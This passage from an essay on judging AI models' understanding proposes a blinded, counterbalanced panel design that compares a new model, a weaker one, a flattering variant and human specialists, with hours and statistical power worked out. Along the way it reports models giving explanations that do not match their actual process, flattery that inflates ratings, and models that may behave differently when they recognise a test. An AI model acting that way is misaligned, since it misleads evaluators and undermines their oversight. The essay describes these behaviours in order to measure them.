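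Other evidence supports the warning. *Claude and performative uncertainty* discusses an experiment in which two older Claude models reported experiences in 0–2% of their answers under ordinary conditions, but in 100% when the same question followed a passage that directed the model's attention to itself. *Eleos AI Research* reports that a later assessment by Eleos found Claude Mythos Preview much less suggestible than Opus 4. Lower suggestibility reduces one source of error, but a model can also give steady answers because it was trained to. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that this newer model calls its self-reports unreliable 97% of the time, a disclaimer that may also come from training.

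A chemist who asks a model how it reached an answer may get an explanation that doesn't match what the model did. Scientific American describes researchers who looked inside Claude as it did simple arithmetic. The process looked nothing like the method taught in schools, yet Claude gave a textbook explanation when they asked how it had solved the problem. Such an explanation may still be good mathematics, and an expert can grade it as mathematics, but it is poor evidence of how the model works. The expert will learn more about what the model can do by giving it a new problem.

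### A design for 12 experts

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model understands one narrow field, and 12 specialists can each give it 20 hours. Each specialist has a one-hour typed conversation with each of four partners: the new model, an older and weaker model, a flattering version of the new model, and a human specialist. The 12 know that their partners include people and machines, but not which is which or how many of each.

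| Specialists | First hour | Second hour | Third hour | Fourth hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | New model | Weaker model | Flattering version | Human |
| 4–6 | Weaker model | Human | New model | Flattering version |
| 7–9 | Human | Flattering version | Weaker model | New model |
| 10–12 | Flattering version | New model | Human | Weaker model |

Each partner appears equally often in each hour and follows each of the others equally often, so that neither tiredness nor contrast with the previous partner favours any of them. Each specialist mentions their credentials and opinions in two of their four conversations. Two specialists do this with each of the six possible pairs of partners, so each partner has six of the twelve specialists mention their credentials and opinions.

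The team writes 32 planted questions in four sets of eight. It rotates the sets so that each partner answers every set three times and no specialist asks the same question twice. In each conversation, the specialist asks the eight questions word for word and uses the rest of the hour freely. Afterwards the specialist privately rates the partner's understanding from 1 to 10 and estimates how many of the eight answers were right. Three other specialists grade each transcript. Two read a rewritten version and one reads the original.

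If the specialists rate the weaker model as highly as the new one, even though the weaker model gets far fewer planted questions right, their ratings are not measuring understanding. If the flattering version gets a higher rating with the same number of right answers, the difference shows how much flattery raises ratings. The ratings given to the human specialists provide a standard, because a 7 for the new model means much more if the humans also average 7 than if they average 9.

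The difference between the questioner's rating and that of the grader who read the original transcript also suggests how much taking part in the conversation changes a verdict. Comparing grades for the original and rewritten transcripts suggests how much style affects it. Three graders are too few to settle the quality of a single transcript, but these comparisons average over many transcripts.

| Work | Hours |
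|---|---|
| Training and writing the failure rules (12 specialists, 3 hours each) | 36 |
| Conversations and private verdicts (48, at 1¼ hours) | 60 |
| Grading (144 readings, at ¾ hour) | 108 |
| Discussion and second verdicts (12 specialists, 3 hours each) | 36 |
| Human specialists who answer questions (12 conversations, 1 hour each) | 12 |
| Organisers' work on questions, rewriting and checking (a rough guess) | 110 |
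| Total | 362 |

The panel evaluation takes about 90 times as long as one expert's four-hour session with a chatbot. Grading takes the largest share of that time, and dropping one grader per transcript would save 36 hours.

This design would detect only fairly large differences. If the gap between a specialist's ratings of two partners has a standard deviation of 2 points across specialists, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of about 1.8 points and would usually miss an average gap of 1 point. For the new model alone, the team would estimate the effect of credentials by comparing six conversations with six others, so it could detect only a very large effect.

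A model that answered all 32 planted questions correctly could still fail up to about 9% of similar questions, at the usual 95% confidence level. Asking each question three times adds little information, because a model that answers correctly once will probably do so again. Finding rare but dangerous errors takes hundreds of cases, which a fixed exam can supply with much less effort than conversation can.

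The team also could not detect a mistaken belief shared by the specialists, the human partners and the writers of the key. An opposing model that contested each answer might expose some such beliefs, but only if the panel took its objections seriously. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. An hour is too short to show how a model adapts to someone over two days, as Claude may have done with Dawkins, so a team that cares about long conversations would have to run some.
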